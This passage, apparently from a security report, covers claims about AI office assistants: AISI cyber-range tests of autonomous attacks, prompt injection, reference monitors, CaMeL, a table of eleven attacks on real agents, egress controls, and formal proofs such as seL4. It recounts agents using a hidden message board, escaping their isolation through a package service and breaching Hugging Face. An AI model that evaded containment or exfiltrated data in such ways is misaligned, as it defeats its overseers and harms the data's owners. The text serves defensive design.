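Worst-case modelling is hardest to defend when it also puts no limit on the attacker's resources. An attacker who can bribe any administrator, break any proxy and keep trying forever will defeat every design. Every security claim is then false, and defences can't be ranked because all of them fail. Li and colleagues start from the premise that "absolute security is unattainable" and that designers must balance risk against usability. RAND graded its attackers for a related reason, to let companies and policymakers match stronger protection to more capable models.

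People who model only realistic attackers risk underestimating them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates of an attack's price also tend to be too high for states, which can reuse methods they have already developed.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an attacker's knowledge and resources are separate. Even Pirch and colleagues limit access. They assume that the attacker can't touch the hardware or log in to the host machine, and that the initial pairing of the agent with its user is secure. A good default is to assume that the attacker knows everything except passwords and keys, then set explicit limits on access, money, time and attempts. The claim about the office assistant changes considerably with these choices.

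| Attacker the firm assumes | What the claim would need |
|---|---|
| An outsider who can send a few emails and does not know the design | A filter that recognises most injected text might be enough |
| The same outsider with full knowledge of the design and many attempts | A check on every outgoing transfer, because the attacker can rehearse against a copy of the filter |
| An outsider who also publishes a software package the assistant installs | The same check, on a machine that the package's code cannot alter |
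| An employee who can edit the list of approved destinations | A second person's approval for every change to the list |
| A state running an OC5 operation | More than the firm could provide, so it should exclude this attacker openly |

The firm should probably make its claim against the third attacker, because almost anybody can publish a package.

### What AI has done to attackers' costs

Money, skill and staff rise together on RAND's scale of attackers. That was a reasonable simplification in 2024, but skill has begun to depend less on money and staff because AI models can carry out attacks by themselves.

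The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this in two ways. The first is a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates it from self-contained tasks in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI had experts' times for just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. Each model could use 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task, and with that limit Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

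In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the figure between 4.1 and 5.0. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above the trend. The tests were too easy to measure Mythos Preview's limit, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and it completed all six every time. AISI cautions that its curve is not a prediction, but if the 4.7-month trend held for the twelve months of the office assistant's claim, attackers' models would end the year handling tasks nearly six times as long as at the start.

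AISI's second measure is the cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network from which the model must steal data held in a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the range as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

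These networks were small and undefended, and the models started with a foothold inside. AISI noted in July that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a noisy attack scored as well as a quiet one. In a staffed network, defenders might have stopped the noisy attack before it finished.

AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional research company, with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details for its domains, and had to obtain the secret that would give them administrative control of the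 research section.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168; GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may come from a single run. It also reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

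Both median costs are below the $1,000 that RAND allows its weakest attacker, and both times are within the several days it allows. But an amateur could not have repeated the result for that price, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and the cost covers only running the model. The range was also easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security reports that a mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. A Windows protection for stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and no security staff were watching.

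Other features of the test probably make the danger look smaller than it is. Most real networks have old, neglected machines, and Zero Energy had none. AISI said better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the range may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Detection by people is therefore the main thing these tests do not measure.

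Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation carried out with OpenAI, supports the same conclusion, though the model failed more often than it succeeded. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Safeguards on commercial models limit who can use these abilities, but they don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the most advanced models. AISI reported narrower gaps in July 2026 but warned that this may not hold for the more recent jumps in ability. A firm making a twelve-month claim should still allow for today's restricted abilities becoming freely available before the claim expires.

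For the office assistant, AISI's ranges are more relevant to breaking the package proxy or misusing a stolen login than to injecting instructions through email. In the attack tree, breaking the proxy costs $60,000. If AI cut that to $6,000 (also an invented figure), it would become the cheapest route left after the firm closes the open channel, below credential theft at $8,000. The firm would then have to reconsider where to spend next.

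### Three assumptions to drop

OpenAI's report concludes from the Hugging Face incident that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, proceed linearly, and are constrained by the limits of individual people's attention and coordination.

An attacker can leave an agent working overnight or over a holiday with little effort if it doesn't need continuous direction, so a firm can't count on the attacker giving up on a slow attack. The firm has to limit attempts itself, for example by blocking a sender after repeated suspicious messages, though the attacker may then switch addresses.

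The second assumption affects the attack tree, where the three routes appear as separate projects. Agents working in parallel can share what they find. An agent that fails to get a record out through email might still discover how the firm names its accounts, which would make the credential theft easier. The team should therefore ask what the attacker would have learned from each failed attack.

The third assumption has protected many small organisations. A skilled group has limited time, and 50,000 customer records might not justify a month of work. If agents do most of the work, a less valuable target can still be worth attacking, and attackers are more likely to find a mistake in an obscure setting.

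This advice rests mainly on one incident, involving an internal research model without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products. OpenAI also had reason to present the failure of its controls as a change affecting everyone. It only predicts that outside attackers will use groups of agents in the same way, although The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. OpenAI itself says that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as before. The office assistant's firm can adopt the advice with fairly little effort by adding to its threat model an outsider who knows the design, works around the clock and pursues all three routes at once.

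## Limiting what the AI system can reach on the network

The office assistant has to read strangers' email, so the firm can't keep injected instructions away from the model. It can try to make the model ignore them, or limit the damage when the model follows them. David C argues for the second approach in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that developers have learned to prevent, and concludes that they may never be able to prevent prompt injection in the same way.

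### Why the model can't carry the claim

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it. A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the visitor's text separate from the command. The database handles commands and data differently, so it never runs the text as a command.

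A language model does not distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions or mark outside text as data. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but says they impose a distinction on a technology that has none. Blocking known phrases is weaker, because an attacker can always find another wording.

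In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that someone with few privileges tricks into misusing its greater ones. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. The firm should therefore design the office assistant as if any stranger who emails it could query the customer database and send mail in the firm's name. David C also recommends that a model have only a person's own privileges while it processes that person's text. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

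The NCSC piece is a judgement about current models and doesn't prove that a better design is impossible. Researchers still treat separating instructions from data as an open problem. But the firm's claim covers the next twelve months, so it can't depend on someone solving that problem.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three US universities and two other organisations, turns this advice into a design. Like Pirch and colleagues, the researchers treat the model as completely untrusted. They apply the policy at the "action boundary", meaning the interfaces the agent uses to read files, run commands, access the network or save anything for later.

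The reference monitor, the checking component that Anderson's panel proposed in 1972, belongs at this boundary. Suppose the office assistant's model generates a request to email a customer record to a supplier. The surrounding software passes the request to the monitor, which checks the address against the approved list and allows or refuses the message. A refused request does not count as a security failure, however bad the request was. The monitor shouldn't be another language model, because an attacker can also write text that causes that model to approve requests it should refuse.

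The monitor that provides complete mediation can consist of several checkpoints, such as a mail gateway and a web proxy, as long as together they cover every route. With agents, it is often hard to decide where to check. A rule about customer data doesn't work at the level of mouse clicks, for example, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that applies its rules to the requests the browser sends to websites, since an agent's clicks can only affect a website through these requests.

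The monitor should follow the principle of least privilege and allow an agent only the access its task requires. Those requirements change with each task, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for software that translates a user's request into a formal policy and verifies the translation. Existing systems usually leave the translation to a language model and don't verify it. The firm can avoid much of this difficulty by setting limits that apply to every task, such as a ban on sending customer records to unknown addresses, because enforcing them doesn't require interpreting an employee's request.

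The agent must also not be able to alter the monitor or its policy. Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source agents and found that all four checked file access at the same privilege level as they processed incoming text. An attacker who took over the text processing could presumably disable the check.

### Tracking where data goes

Access control limits which data a component can have, while information-flow control also limits what the component can do with that data. The software labels data, for example as "customer record" or "text from an outsider", and keeps the labels when a program copies or combines the data. If the assistant copies a customer's phone number into a draft email, the draft gets the "customer record" label, and the mail gateway blocks any attempt to send it to an unapproved address.

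This tracking fails inside a language model. When a model has read a customer record, a stranger's email and an employee's request, nobody can reliably tell which of them influenced a given sentence of its output, so the safe course is to give the output all three labels. After a few steps almost everything carries every label, and the monitor has to block most of the agent's work. Researchers call this problem label explosion. The firm can allow exceptions, such as releasing a particular record or trusting a particular document for one purpose, but an attacker may be able to exploit a badly chosen exception.

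CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, reduces the problem by making the model plan first. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send some meeting minutes to the address in a supplier's latest email. The model writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the minutes. A separate interpreter runs the program and checks its actions against the policy. The supplier's email cannot add a step, because the model writes the program before the software opens the email. The email can still supply a false address, so the policy has to restrict recipients too. The design also needs tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email", so that the policy can refer to them.

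CaMeL's restrictions also stop agents from finishing some legitimate tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) measured the loss on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% |
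| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 to 9 percentage points, so GPT-5.5's small loss could be due to chance. More capable models tended to lose less, but Claude Fable 5, which did best without CaMeL, lost 21 points.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) measured both attack success and task completion. With CaMeL, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which looks for injected text and removes it, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test cases, so the difference in security may be only one successful attack with CaMeL compared with three with PromptArmor.

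Most firms would choose PromptArmor on those numbers, and they might be right if they only needed to claim that leaks will be rare. But the claim about the office assistant is that no outsider will cause any leak, and an outsider can keep rewording an email until it gets past a filter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites earlier detectors of injected instructions that failed once attackers designed their text to beat them.

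### Eleven attacks on real agents

To support its position, the paper sorts eleven demonstrated attacks by the security principle that each system broke. All eleven breached secure information flow, meaning that data or instructions crossed a boundary they should not have. The table lists the other principles. The paper uses "human weak link" to mean a design that depends too heavily on people making the right security decision.

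| Attack | Result | Other principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Exfiltration | Private emails and other data reached an attacker | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin AI Exposed Ports | An attacker could reach the agent's files from the internet | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT Long-Term Memory SpAIware | Later conversations went to an attacker | Tamper resistance |
| Amp AI Code Arbitrary Command Execution | The agent changed its own security settings | Tamper resistance |
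| DeepSeek AI Account Takeover | An attacker took over a user's account | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Model output controlled the user's terminal | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator Prompt Injection | Personal details went to an attacker's web page | Human weak link |
| Devin AI Secret Leaks | Passwords and keys left the agent's environment | Least privilege |
| Cursor AgentFlayer | A support ticket caused the agent to leak secrets | Least privilege |
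| Claude Code Exfiltration | Secrets left a developer's machine | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page led the agent to run harmful commands | Least privilege, human weak link |

The classification is fairly loose. The paper's descriptions add least privilege for the ChatGPT memory attack, and complete mediation and tamper resistance for the Cursor attack. Ten of the eleven attacks come from security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, so the table doesn't measure how common each failure is. But it shows that a control outside the model could have stopped or limited each attack.

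Asking the user to approve every page the agent visits might have stopped the ChatGPT Operator attack, but the paper rejects this because users may lack the expertise or patience to judge each request. It recommends sandboxing or information-flow control instead, but acknowledges that nobody has yet built a suitable version for AI models.

### Closing the office assistant's ways out

Egress control matters most here because the firm's claim is about records leaving. Vercel, which sells a sandbox for running agents' code, offers three network settings: unrestricted internet access, no outside access, and access only to named destinations. The default is unrestricted access, so a customer who doesn't change the setting has no egress control.

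The office assistant can't work from only a short list of destinations, because it also reads public web pages. A request for a page sends information to whoever runs the site, so a hijacked assistant could leak a record while it appeared to be reading. The firm could divide the assistant in two. One half would read outside email and browse the web without access to customer records, and the other would handle the records and contact only approved destinations. This split is close to David C's rule about privileges. It makes the assistant less useful, because the half that handles records can no longer look anything up on the web.

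The firm should consider who the assistant could reach through each entry on the approved list. If the firm approves a public file-sharing site, the assistant can share files with anyone who has an account there, including the attacker. If it approves all its customers' email addresses, the assistant could send one customer's record to another without breaking the rule. The mail gateway should therefore check that the recipient is the customer whose record is being sent.

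Shared services are easier to overlook. The package proxy can reach the outside world, so an assistant that can choose what requests the proxy sends can reach it too. The firm could have the proxy download approved packages on a fixed schedule and hand out stored copies, so that the assistant's requests never trigger outside ones. Even an approved server can pass data on. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security company AIR found such a route out of Vercel's sandbox in October 2026. Vercel had no patch at the time, and AIR had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw.

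An AI system can also send data out through name lookups. Before a computer connects to a website, it requests the site's numerical address from a name server, and that request may leave the firm's network even if a firewall then blocks the connection. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), a public vulnerability record from June, describes this gap in Docker Sandboxes, another product for confining agents. The product applied its list of approved destinations to web traffic but not to name lookups. The firm should apply the same list to both.

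Credentials should stay outside the sandbox as well. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains that any program inside a sandbox can read a credential stored there, and that an attacker who copies it can keep using it long after the sandbox stops. Vercel's firewall instead adds the credential to a request as it leaves the sandbox. The firewall then has to check where the request is going. PCQuest reports that on 30 November 2026 Docker patched a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that could send credentials to unapproved destinations without the developer's fresh approval after a third-party add-on changed.

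A hijacked assistant can still use a credential that it can't copy, so the database should limit what the credential allows. Suppose the assistant normally needs 200 records a day and the firm sets a daily limit of 300 (both figures are invented). Copying all 50,000 records would then take 167 days, which gives the firm time to notice. The limit can't guarantee the claim that no records leak, because a single leaked record would make it false.

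### What extra layers are worth

Suppose the firm has three controls between a hijacked model and a leak: the division of the assistant into two halves, the check at the mail gateway, and a monitor that stops unusual transfers. Suppose also that each control fails 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that all three controls run on the same machine, and that 1 time in 50 a fault in the machine disables them all. Each control still fails 1 time in 10 overall. In the other 98% of cases, each one therefore fails with probability (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 0.082. The chance that all three fail together is

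0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205,

or about 1 in 49. The protection is roughly 20 times weaker than the firm thought, and testing the controls one at a time wouldn't reveal this, because each still fails 1 time in 10.

The earlier example assumed 73 injection attempts in a year. If the model obeyed all of them and the attempts were independent of each other, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 7% with independent controls and 78% with the shared machine. A real fault might also persist, so an attacker who found it could get through every time.

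Adding a fourth control with the same failure rate to the same machine would improve the joint failure rate only from 1 in 49 to 1 in 50. Separating the three existing controls, so that a shared fault disables all three 1 time in 500, would improve it to about 1 in 340. The firm should look for shared machines, passwords and administrators before it buys another control.

### The isolation that OpenAI assumed

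In the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several protections depended on one shared service. OpenAI ran each agent in its own closed container with no direct internet connection. Agents that needed software got it from an internal package service similar to the office assistant's proxy. The agents were isolated only if that service did nothing but deliver packages.

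That assumption was false, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three security principles that the setup violated. The service could contact outside systems on an agent's behalf, so the network restrictions did not achieve complete mediation. Agents in runs meant to be separate could leave messages for each other in the service, which violated secure information flow. Access intended for fetching packages gave the agents the wider internet, which violated least privilege.

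People noticed signs of trouble well before the break-in. According to OpenAI, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the package service unavailable, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline and, over the next day, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July.

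Agents reached the internet again on 8 July through a different, previously unknown flaw. The repair had fixed particular weaknesses but had not changed the assumption that a large shared service could safely sit on the boundary. The incident response leaders still did not understand why the message board mattered.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. An alert on 19 July about activity inside OpenAI's own network led to the explanation. On 20 July, eight weeks after the internal team's first sighting, investigators found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced during its response, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

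OpenAI first cut off outside network access for these workloads and then removed the package service from that environment. It now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service, except a cached service for specific needs. Two separate layers enforce the network limits, and technical controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own boundary. Serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

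OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible, but the company reached this conclusion after studying the attack. The June alert also reached people in time, but they let the test continue.

### Can containment hold?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* responds to the objection that sufficiently robust models would make outside controls unnecessary. The paper accepts that defences built into models can prevent many attacks, and that outside controls add expense, slow the system and make it less useful. It replies that ordinary language is ambiguous, so a model may misjudge what the user has authorised, and that a model's behaviour can change between runs or after a small change in its input. A second model acting as a guard helps, but attackers can combine text that fools the guard with text that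 fools the first model. The paper would still let models reason and plan, as CaMeL does, while a separate mechanism authorises each protected action.

This reply is convincing for a claim like the office assistant's, which a single successful attack would disprove. It is less convincing about ambiguity, because somebody still has to turn the firm's intentions into a formal policy and can misread them. The paper acknowledges this and leaves the problem open.

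The other objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. The paper replies that OpenAI's protections failed because they did not fully apply the principles, so the incident doesn't show that containment is impossible. That is true, but the reply is weaker than it seems, because after almost any escape somebody can describe the unguarded route as a failure of complete mediation. OpenAI's agents also found previously unknown flaws in a commercial product of a kind that most firms depend on. The researchers themselves say that containment is especially hard to build and validate when it relies on large, general-purpose services.

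A better argument for explicit rules is that they are easier to improve than a model's behaviour. People can read the rules and check the software against them, and they can sometimes prove parts of a small monitor correct. If the monitor works, removing a permission never allows something that the old rules prohibited, whereas retraining a model comes with no such guarantee.

The objection does give the firm a good reason to put less software within the agent's reach. The firm could replace the office assistant's package proxy with a read-only folder that an administrator refills once a week. Employees would sometimes wait a few days for a new package, but a hijacked assistant would have no package service to take over.

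## What can be proved, and why absolute guarantees are disputed

A mathematical proof can cover every request an AI agent might make, while testing covers only the attacks somebody tried. This makes proofs attractive for the small checking programs between an agent and the network. Proofs support some of the strongest claims in computer security, but they have also caused long arguments because researchers have repeatedly defeated systems whose proofs contained no mistakes.

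### What a formal proof consists of

A formal proof of security starts from a formal model, a mathematical description of the states a system can be in and how it moves between them. (This is a different sense of "model" from "AI model".) The proof also needs a property, stated in the same mathematical language, and a derivation, the chain of logical steps from the formal model to the property. In a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof assistant checks every step.

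The invented office assistant's mail gateway is a small example. Let A be the firm's list of approved addresses and S the set of addresses the gateway has sent mail to, which starts empty. If the assistant asks to send a message to an address in A, the gateway sends it and adds the address to S. Otherwise it does nothing. The firm wants to prove that S ⊆ A, meaning every address in S is also in A. This is true at the start, because S is empty. If it is true before a request, it is still true afterwards, because the gateway only adds addresses that are in A. It therefore stays true after any number of requests in any order.

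Nothing in the proof depends on the AI model, so the result holds whatever the AI model outputs.

The property is slightly wrong, though. If an administrator takes a former supplier off the list in June, S still contains the supplier's address from May, so S ⊆ A becomes false even though no record has leaked. The firm should instead prove that each address was on the list when the gateway sent the message. More seriously, the formal model includes only email, so a record could leave through a name lookup and the proof would still be valid. Trustworthy Systems, a research group at UNSW Sydney, warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

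### The proofs about seL4

The group is best known for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart). With about 10,000 lines of verified code, it comes close to what Anderson's panel asked for in 1972, a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely.

In 2009 Klein and colleagues proved that seL4's program code does only what its specification allows. The work took about 25 person-years. At that time, even the strictest levels of the Common Criteria, the international certification scheme, did not require a proof about the code itself.

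Later proofs took less effort because they could start from the specification, which is much simpler than the code. Sewell and colleagues proved integrity in 10 person-months. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues then spent 51 person-months proving a confidentiality property that covers 8,830 lines of C code, as reported in *seL4*.

Their proof concerns partitions, groups of programs that the kernel keeps separate. Take two states of the system, s and t, that look identical to a spy's partition but contain different secrets elsewhere. If s′ and t′ are the states one step later, the property is roughly

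s ≈ t ⇒ s′ ≈ t′,

where ≈ means "looks identical to the spy". The spy's view therefore never comes to depend on the secrets, apart from flows that the policy allows. Murray and colleagues assumed that every program running on the kernel is malicious, that all of them cooperate, and that they know the kernel's code and configuration.

The proof revealed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a program could work out whether another partition still held a reference. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by restricting how administrators set the system up. The proof added assurance, but they write that it made seL4 no more secure than before, apart from small changes to the implementation.

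seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which all this depends.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct | A programmer made a mistake in them |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel in a valid state | The kernel starts in a state that the proof does not cover |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | Somebody tampers with it, or a cosmic ray changes a memory cell |
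| The assembly code manages caches and address translation correctly | The processor uses out-of-date data |
| No device writes to memory directly, or such devices behave | A faulty network card overwrites the kernel |
| The developers found every condition under which virtual memory behaves normally for the kernel | They missed one, and the proof assistant did not force them to be complete |
| The formal model includes every channel through which information can flow (confidentiality only) | The developers say they know this one to be false |

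The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in its verified code since 2009, in either testing or use. It has found defects in configurations without a proof, such as the multicore version, and small ones in every class of unverified code. The project benefits from reporting a good record, but this difference between verified and unverified code is what one would expect if the proofs work.

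The effort required limits what a firm can verify. If the office assistant's checking program had, say, 2,000 lines, verifying it at the rate of seL4's first proof would take 5.7 person-years. The real figure could be quite different because proof effort need not grow in proportion to size.

### How attackers get round a correct proof

Murray and colleagues give three reasons why published security proofs have failed: faulty logic, unrealistic assumptions, and a proved property that was too weak or did not mean what people thought. Machine checking has nearly eliminated faulty logic, but attackers have successfully exploited the other two weaknesses.

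Spectre, a processor flaw that researchers disclosed in January 2018, is the best-known case. Processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work has already moved data into the cache, a small fast memory. An attacker who times their own memory accesses can tell which locations the discarded work touched. This can leak a secret even though no program read it against the rules. Heiser points out in *Time Protection* that people had known about timing channels for decades but largely ignored them outside military-type systems.

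Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, counts Spectre as a violation of seL4's confidentiality guarantee and as an example of a danger that nobody could name in advance. The second claim is unfair, because Murray and colleagues had excluded timing channels from their proof and named shared caches as one that certainly existed. Their theorem remains true. But a customer who heard that seL4 had "proved confidentiality" and didn't read the exclusions would still have lost secrets, and Böhme's description is more useful to that customer.

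Murray and colleagues argued that nobody could fully remove timing channels on ordinary hardware, and that the realistic aim was to make them slower. Whether a slower channel is safe enough depends on the secret. At one bit a minute, a channel would take more than 15 years to leak a one-megabyte file, but just over two hours to leak a 128-bit encryption key.

The seL4 researchers have since built defences called time protection. The kernel divides the larger cache between partitions, clears the smaller ones when it switches between partitions, and makes every switch take a fixed time. Proving that this works has been difficult. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, explains that the formal model had to start recording which memory addresses the kernel touches. This broke many existing proofs, which had relied on nothing changing at those points, and more than 685 breakages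 remained after the team had repaired others. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* also lists a proof for the multi-core version as work in progress.

Compilers, which turn source code into processor instructions, show a similar pattern. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source code requires. Researchers tested it with randomly generated programs for about six years of processor time. According to seL4, they found none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler they tested. They did find errors in parts that the proof didn't cover. Böhme describes a later study by Kang and colleagues that found a false axiom in CompCert's proof, which meant that a compiled program could compute an unexpected result.

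A compiler that has been proved to preserve a program's results can still remove a security measure. For example, a program may overwrite a password with zeros when it has finished with it. Because nothing ever reads the zeros, the compiler can delete the instruction to save time. The program's results are unchanged, so the theorem holds, but the password stays in memory. In another case that Böhme reports, Bognar and colleagues examined two designs with security proofs for protected areas inside small processors. They identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and found a successful attack through each one.

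### Two narrow claims that hold against any attacker

Some guarantees do not depend on the attacker's skill or computing power. The oldest example is the one-time pad, a cipher whose key is a random string of bits as long as the message. The sender computes the ciphertext C = M ⊕ K from the message M and the key K, where ⊕ flips each bit of the message that lines up with a 1 in the key. Claude Shannon published the proof of its perfect secrecy in 1949. For any n-bit message and ciphertext, exactly one key turns the first into the second, and each key has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so every message is equally likely to produce a given ciphertext. An eavesdropper who thought there was a 70% chance that the message was "yes" before intercepting the ciphertext should still think 70% afterwards, even with unlimited computing power.

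Perfect secrecy still requires two people to share a key as long as all their messages combined, and to use each part only once. Soviet services reused some of their one-time pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read parts of the traffic. A one-time pad also doesn't protect a message from changes. In the usual encoding of text, the digits 1 and 9 differ by one bit, so an attacker who knows where the amount appears in a payment order can change £100 to £900 by flipping that bit in the ciphertext.

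A data diode is a network link that can carry data in only one direction. One common design has a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other, so no software at the receiving end can send anything back through it. The office assistant's firm could use one to send logs to its log store. A hijacked assistant could then write false log entries but could not read the customer records in the store. The guarantee covers only that link, not a second cable, a memory stick or an administrator with a laptop. The sender also gets no confirmation that anything arrived.

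A one-way link is harder to build in software than it looks. Sison describes one made from shared memory, which one program may write to and another may only read. Reading changes the shared cache, and the writer can detect the change by timing its own accesses, so information flows backwards. Having the kernel copy data between separate areas of memory removed the leak in tests, but added roughly 19% to 34% overhead for each block of memory copied.

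### Undecidable in general, decidable in particular

One argument against absolute guarantees comes from a theorem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), by Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman. The paper describes permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and rights in the cells. Commands change the table. One command might check that a user owns a file and then give another user the right to read it, while another command might create a new user. The theorem concerns whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell where it does not belong.

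Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that such a table can imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time:

- Each square of the tape becomes a user, and the symbol on the square becomes a right that this user holds over itself.
- Each user holds a right called "own" over the user for the next square, which keeps the squares in order.
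- The machine's current state becomes a further right, which the user for the current square holds over itself.
- Each instruction becomes a command. Take the instruction "in state q, on symbol X, write Y, move right and enter state p". The command checks that a user holds q and X over itself and owns the next user. It then deletes q and X, enters Y in their place, and gives the next user the right p over itself.
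- When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new user.

The right that represents the halting state appears in the table exactly when the machine halts. A program that could resolve the permissions question for every table could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every system. It leaves open whether somebody can prove a particular system safe, and designers can choose systems that are easy to analyse. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman gave a method that works whenever each command makes only one change. If no command can create anything new, the table has a finite number of possible contents, so a program could in principle check them all. With 5 programs, 6 resources and 3 rights, there are 90 yes-or-no entries and 2⁹⁰ possible tables, about 10²⁷,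 which is far too many to check one by one. The firm can avoid this search by giving the office assistant no way to change permissions, so that the current table gives the answer.

seL4 is more flexible than that, because programs can create objects and pass on rights. Sewell and colleagues still proved that in suitable configurations no program's authority will grow.

Böhme uses a broader result, Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide, for all programs, any question about behaviour whose answer is "yes" for some and "no" for others. The same reply applies, and Böhme accepts that such limits have never stopped progress in practice. Analysis tools use approximations, so they either report flaws that don't exist or miss some that do. His stronger point is that nobody knows how to measure how much these approximations weaken the guarantee.

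### What observation can and cannot refute

One successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but years without one don't show that it is secure, because an attack may come tomorrow. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) concludes from this that no observation could refute a claim that a security measure is necessary.

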